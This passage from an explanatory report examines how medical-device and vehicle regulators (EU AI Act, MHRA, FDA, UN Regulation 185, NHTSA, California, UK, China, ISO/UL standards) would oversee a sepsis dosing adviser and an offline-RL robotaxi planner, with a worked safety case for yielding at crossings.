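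- If a system keeps learning after release, the developer must reduce the risk that its own biased outputs shape its future inputs. An adviser that retrains on decisions it influenced carries exactly this risk.

The Act also has a version of a change plan. A change doesn't trigger a new assessment under the Act if the developer specifies it in advance and the first assessment covers it. The developer would still need to check whether the Medical Device Regulation requires the notified body to approve the change.

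The 2026 Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices such as the sepsis adviser. The Medical Device Regulation applies now. Both laws could still change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act's product list where most of the high-risk duties wouldn't apply directly, and relaxing the Regulation's Rule 11. A company planning for 2028 should check both laws again before it fixes its trial design.

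### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in Great Britain under regulations from 2002, which derive from older EU law and have no equivalent of Rule 11. The same adviser could therefore start in a lower risk class there than in the EU, even though a wrong dose is equally dangerous in both places.

In 2024 the MHRA launched the AI Airlock, a programme in which developers work with regulators on evidence problems that existing rules handle badly. One question suited to the programme is how to validate a retrained treatment policy when nobody knows the correct dose. Taking part doesn't authorise a product for sale. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, so a company starting development now may face different requirements by the time it applies.

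### Monitoring after release

Companies still have legal duties after authorisation. In its clearance letter for the fluid software, FDA reminds Edwards to report adverse events, investigate and correct faults, and document design changes, even those that don't need a new application. FDA can also add duties for a particular type of product. It did so for the Sepsis ImmunoScore, another sepsis detection tool, according to Akin's *FDA Authorizes First AI-Enabled Test to Predict Sepsis*. In the EU, the manufacturer of a class III device must update its safety report at least once a year and has 10 days to report a death linked to the device. Great Britain tightened its monitoring rules in June 2025.

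Incident reports work well for a pump that catches fire but badly for a dosing policy, because somebody first has to suspect that the advice caused the harm. If 20% of patients with sepsis die even with properly chosen doses, a doctor who loses a patient after a slightly excessive dose will usually blame the sepsis. A policy that raised mortality from 20% to 22% would cause 20 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, possibly without anyone filing a report.

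Comparing death rates could reveal such a problem, but it would take years. A comparison would need about 6,500 patients with the advice and 6,500 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, according to the formula in the section on trials. A hospital group with 2,000 eligible patients a year would need six and a half years to reach that total. A simple before-and-after comparison would also mix the policy's effect with changes in the patients and in other treatments.

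In the meantime, hospitals can watch for earlier signs by tracking how often inputs arrive late, how often the advice falls outside what the logged data covers or hits a hard limit, and how often doctors override it. For each measure, they can set a level in advance at which they switch the advice off. They also need to investigate a falling override rate. To find out whether patients are better off, a hospital group could keep using the switching design of the VASSPR trial after release and pool its results with other groups to get an answer sooner.

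## What vehicle regulators and safety standards require

A driverless taxi has no human driver to reject a bad decision the way a doctor can, so the law has to treat the planner as the driver. Suppose a company has trained its planner by offline reinforcement learning on driving logs and wants to carry passengers in Europe, the United States, Britain and China. European authorities must approve a vehicle's design before anyone can sell it. In the US, the company certifies its own vehicle, and the federal regulator mostly acts afterwards.

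### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, countries at the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, voted for the first global rules on automated driving, which come in two parallel versions. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the US, China and Canada but has no mutual recognition. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, and that 13 countries backed Regulation No. 26.

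Regulation No. 185 will probably take effect at the end of January 2027, and the company can't hold an approval under it in 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the text on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object. That would take 13 objections, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote.

The rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task within defined conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. They require four main kinds of evidence.

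The first is a *safety management system*, the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks. UN News (2026) reports that auditors must check it and that it must cover the system's whole life. For a learned planner, auditors could ask who may change the reward and who decides that a retrained version is ready. Good answers show that the company is careful but don't establish that the planner is safe.

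The second is a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, the safety case must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The third is testing in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Authorities audit the company's choice of scenarios, and the company must show that its simulators are credible. The fourth is *in-service monitoring*, in which the company tracks the system's performance after release and reports significant safety events to the authority.

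Session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, show that the drafts rely more on these procedures and arguments than on tests with a fixed pass mark. This makes it harder for a company to train its planner to pass a known test, but the approval is then only as reliable as the authority's ability to find flaws in the argument.

The human benchmark is also open to interpretation. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, and does not presume that any one approach is better than the others. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard using different definitions of that driver. WP.29 is due to adopt the guidance in March 2027.

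### Where the car may stop, and who may help it

The UN rules also require a safe fallback that ends in a *mitigated risk condition*, which is similar to the minimal risk condition described earlier. The details are not yet final. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada proposed in September 2026 examples of resting positions (in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot) and a duty to select a suitable condition as well as try to reach it. The working group has postponed deciding how to treat a stopping place that contributes to a later collision. Until it decides, the company should defend its choice of stopping places in the safety case.

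Remote staff raise a similar problem. A British paper for the working group distinguishes four remote activities: switching the system off, monitoring the fleet, giving the car information, and driving it. It suggests that new requirements might cover what the car does when expected help doesn't arrive. Incorrect help matters just as much for the taxi company, as the remote agent's mistake about the school bus in Austin showed.

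### How European type approval works

Under type approval, the company submits a vehicle design to one national authority. A technical service, usually a private testing organisation, inspects documents, watches tests and audits the company. A certificate from the authority allows the company to sell vehicles of that type throughout the EU, as long as it keeps building them as approved.

The EU already has its own rules for driverless vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, which set requirements for the safety management system, traffic scenarios, validation results from simulators and reports on vehicles in use. The taxi company can therefore start preparing most of its evidence without waiting for the UN regulation. As first adopted, the EU scheme was limited to 1,500 cars of each type per year, enough for a pilot but not for a fleet the size of Waymo's. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring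 the UN regulation into its framework soon after adoption.

Each member state decides where driverless vehicles may operate and who may carry passengers, so a certificate alone doesn't entitle the company to run a taxi service.

Splitting the work between companies complicates approval. If a start-up supplies the planner to several carmakers, approving the driving system separately would avoid repeating the audit for every car. According to a second British paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear. If the policy was learned offline, the start-up may be the only company that has seen the training log, even though the carmaker signs the safety case.

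### What the United States requires

American carmakers certify that each vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which include rules for brakes, lights and crash protection. NHTSA doesn't approve designs before sale, and the standards don't test whether a planner yields to pedestrians. A self-driving taxi with a steering wheel and pedals can therefore comply without any federal review of its driving.

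Vehicles without manual controls have a harder time meeting safety standards, because some standards assume a human driver. Manufacturers can seek an exemption, but it normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that nearly forty commenters identified provisions that may be outdated, including manual-control requirements that may impede driverless cars. In June 2026, NHTSA published 14 rules removing obsolete text.

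Once robotaxis are on the road, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes, including those of prototypes on public roads. Since June 2025, they have had five days to report the most serious ones. NHTSA describes these crashes as a primary source of information about possible defects. The order doesn't require reports of every near miss or failure to yield, so a planner could frighten pedestrians daily without anyone having to report it.

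A company that finds a safety defect must also issue a recall, notifying NHTSA within five working days and fixing the defect free of charge. The fix can be a software update, as in Waymo's school bus recall. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall itself.

The UN vote doesn't automatically change this. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each party is expected to start a process to adopt some or all of a global regulation, and must give its reasons in writing if it concludes that it can't. That process could take years and end without an American rule.

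Congress may act sooner. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require developers to prepare a safety case and would raise the cap on exempted vehicles to 90,000. Planning as if the bill were law would be risky. In October 2026, NHTSA was still collecting ideas for voluntary guidance, which might include a chapter on the safety case. The comment period runs until July 2027.

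### California's permits

State permits provide much of the pre-launch control that federal law lacks. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which closes a gap in a system designed to ticket drivers.

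The revised permit rules that the DMV proposed in April 2025 would require a safety case and at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for cars. Developers should confirm the final wording before applying. The mileage alone would be weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would still be consistent with 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from the safety case.

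### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to improve road safety overall. The second aim adds to the first because automated taxis might match careful drivers on each trip but still increase total harm by putting many more vehicles on the road.

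The government authorises the vehicle, and one company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, takes legal responsibility for how it drives. A taxi with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator. Special inspectors can investigate incidents. The responsible companies commit a crime if they withhold safety information or give false safety information.

Most of this is not yet in force. The government planned to introduce the full scheme in the second half of 2027 and brought forward permits for pilot passenger services to spring 2026. If a pilot service resembles a taxi service, the local taxi licensing authority must consent to the permit. The company could therefore begin with a pilot, but completing it wouldn't establish whether the taxi qualifies for full authorisation.

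China's mandatory standard had been drafted and was going through approval in June 2026, according to Wang (2026) in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. It builds on the global regulation and adds standard test scenarios. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) mentions more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which need a human ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not. The taxi company may therefore have to pass specific Chinese tests as well as make the general argument that satisfies a European authority.

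### What three technical standards contribute

A company can use voluntary standards to build its safety case. They don't replace a permit or an approval, but if the company ignores them, an assessor will probably ask why.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a planner might run as designed and still misjudge a person pushing a bicycle over a crossing. The standard's term for the circumstances that set off such a failure is *triggering conditions*. Under the standard, developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then reduce the known hazards and search for unknown ones. Its companion, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed processor.

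**UL 4600** covers the whole safety case for an autonomous product. Koopman, who criticised the counting of school bus incidents, led the work on its first version. The standard lists topics that the safety case has to address, along with common mistakes. It calls for independent assessment and for *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case is still true after release. It doesn't set an acceptable crash rate, so a company that follows it still has to decide how safe its product must be.

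**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, covers safety requirements for AI components in road vehicles, the life cycle of their datasets and the argument that a trained component is good enough. A PAS is a specification that ISO publishes before a full standard exists. This one is the most relevant of the three to a driving log because it addresses whether the data represent the conditions in which the car will drive. It doesn't set a minimum number of examples.

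### A safety case for yielding at crossings

Suppose the company claims: "In its approved area, at up to 12 metres per second (43 km/h), the taxi yields to anyone on a marked crossing, or about to step onto it, at least as reliably as a careful and competent driver." With a response time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², the taxi needs 24 metres to stop from that top speed. The invented fragment below shows how the company might support the claim.

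| Narrower claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The list of crossing situations is complete enough | Hazard analysis under ISO 21448, local crash reports, near misses in the log | Nobody can list a situation that nobody has thought of |
| The car detects the pedestrian at least 24 metres away | Track and road tests in different light and weather, with people of different sizes | A parked van may hide the pedestrian until later |
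| The log and reward support learning to yield | Support audit, and a penalty for every failure to yield | Recorded pedestrians reacted to the recorded driver |
| The planner yields when detection is correct | 3,000 simulated crossings without a failure | Simulated pedestrians may be too patient |
| A monitor brakes if the planner doesn't yield | Deliberately bad plans, tried on a test track | The monitor may miss the same people as the planner |
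| The taxi yields on real roads | Supervised driving, then driverless trips with every crossing recorded | Dangerous encounters are rare |
| The claim stays true after updates | Regression tests, and a preset failure rate at which the company withdraws the release | A change elsewhere in the software may affect yielding |

The argument is weakest where it relies on the log to justify what the planner learned about pedestrians waiting at the kerb. Suppose the log contains 10,000 approaches to a waiting pedestrian. In 9,000, the driver slowed and the pedestrian crossed. In the other 1,000, the driver kept going, the pedestrian waited, and nobody was hurt. If the reward favours progress and penalises only collisions, driving on looks like the better choice because it saves time and never led to a collision in the log. This choice would pass the support audit, because 1,000 examples are plenty.

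But those pedestrians waited partly because they could see that the car wasn't stopping, and some drivers may have kept going because the pedestrian waved them through. A child running after a ball won't wait. If the company builds its simulated pedestrians from the same log, they will wait as well, and driving on will look harmless in simulation too.

Penalising every failure to yield corrects the reward, and counting those failures instead of collisions makes the simulation more demanding. Neither change shows that the planner can recognise a pedestrian who steps out without waiting. To show that, the company needs to stage encounters with dummies on a track and simulate pedestrians who sometimes step out this way. Whoever chooses how often the simulated pedestrians do so should explain that choice in the safety case.

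The test results also don't rule out frequent failures across a large fleet. After 3,000 independent crossings without a failure, a failure rate of up to one in 1,000 is still plausible. If 4,000 taxis each meet 20 pedestrians at crossings a day, that rate would mean up to 80 failures daily. A monitor that catches 90% of them would reduce this to eight, provided its errors are independent of the planner's. The company would need about 240,000 crossings without a failure to show that the planner alone fails no more than once a day. It can run that many in a simulator, but running more crossings won't correct errors in how the simulator models pedestrians.

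To compare the planner with a careful driver, the company would have to measure how often attentive drivers yield at similar crossings. Drivers in the invented log failed to yield one time in ten. If the company used that average as its benchmark, a planner that failed to yield to one pedestrian in ten would pass. A careful driver presumably does much better.

### Watching for the next failure

In-service monitoring could show that the safety claim no longer holds before anyone gets hurt. A European Commission paper for the UN working group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested possible warning measures on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an *area under the curve* of 0.883, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the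 time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

These are useful signals for rear-end crashes, but the distance to the vehicle ahead is not evidence for the claim about crossings. To support that claim, the company should count the pedestrians who had to stop, step back or run, and divide by the number of encounters at crossings.

AAMVA, which represents the officials who run state motor vehicle departments, wants regulators to see data beyond the safety case. It also proposes a central repository where manufacturers would document software updates and the reasons for them. The repository would help regulators connect a new pattern of failures with a recent update, and might let one state learn from another's incidents. In its comments on the global regulation, Consumer Reports (2026) also discussed the data and reporting needed for credible oversight.

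### Certify yourself or ask first?

Self-certification is cheaper and quicker at the start, though state permits offset some of the savings. The company needs no federal auditor to approve its planner and can usually install a safety fix as soon as it is ready. But it faces more legal uncertainty, since NHTSA can decide that its cars have a defect after thousands are on the road. Under prior approval, the company pays for audits and waits for a decision, but one approval under the 1958 agreement can allow it to sell in many countries.

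The best argument for self-certification is that delaying deployment can also hurt people. By Waymo's own figures, a fleet like its current one avoids about 0.8 crashes with serious injuries or deaths a week compared with human drivers, so holding it back for six months would mean roughly 21 more such crashes. But this argument only helps a company whose cars are already known to be safer, and Waymo's record doesn't show that a newcomer's different planner is safe.

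The case for prior approval is stronger for the newcomer. A fleet of 100 taxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would take about 17 years to cover the 95 million miles needed to show a 50% reduction in serious crashes. During that time, other road users would bear the risk without having agreed to it. Reviewing the company's reasoning before launch is one of the few checks available early enough to protect them.

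Prior approval has its own weakness, because the approved system will soon change. An authority would have caught Waymo's school bus fault beforehand only if it had considered the update that caused it important enough to review and had tested the software's behavior around school buses. The UN working group still lists "system updates and thresholds" among its open items. If every retrained policy needs full approval, companies will delay useful fixes, but if almost none does, the certificate will gradually stop matching the software in use.

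A sensible compromise would make outside review depend on the type of change and the company's record. An independent assessor should review a new planner or reward before driverless use. The company could release a small fix under procedures that the authority has already audited, and the authority could stop the release. This would resemble the change plans that the FDA accepts for medical devices.

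### Does anyone ask about the log?

Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick describes the UN regulation as technology neutral in *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). It sets requirements for driving without prescribing how a company builds the automated driver. An authority reviewing the safety case can ask about training data, but the published summaries of the regulation mention no specific test of whether the logged data covers the planner's choices.

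Some governments think this leaves a gap. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would cover the data life cycle, model development, validation and changes. It would involve audits of the company's procedures but set no technical tests. Japan has proposed examining *end-to-end* systems separately, in which one model does everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may struggle to find out why such a model caused an accident. The working group for the next phase has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments, so the taxi company is unlikely to get binding answers soon.

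An older UN guidance paper on AI in vehicles, described by GlobalAutoRegs, recommends validating AI systems before deployment but doesn't say how. In the US, NHTSA presented research on AI training and validation methods at a public meeting in November 2025, but this research imposes no duty on developers. The EU AI Act's data requirements don't apply directly to vehicles that need type approval. The voluntary standards, particularly ISO/PAS 8800, are therefore the clearest source of questions about coverage.

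None of these laws or standards appears to require off-policy evidence explicitly. The closest legal requirement is the UN rule on simulator credibility. Scoring a new planner in a simulator fitted to driving logs is a form of model-based off-policy evaluation, and under this rule the company has to show that the simulator is credible. The company would have no equivalent duty to report the effective sample size of a reweighted log or the number of manoeuvres that the log does not support.

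The company should put the support audit in its safety case anyway, next to the claim that the planner learned to yield. An assessor could then ask how many different pedestrians appear in the data supporting each recommended manoeuvre, whether those pedestrians were reacting to the recorded driver, and what the company did about situations the log doesn't contain. A regulator could require assessors to ask these questions without prescribing a learning algorithm.
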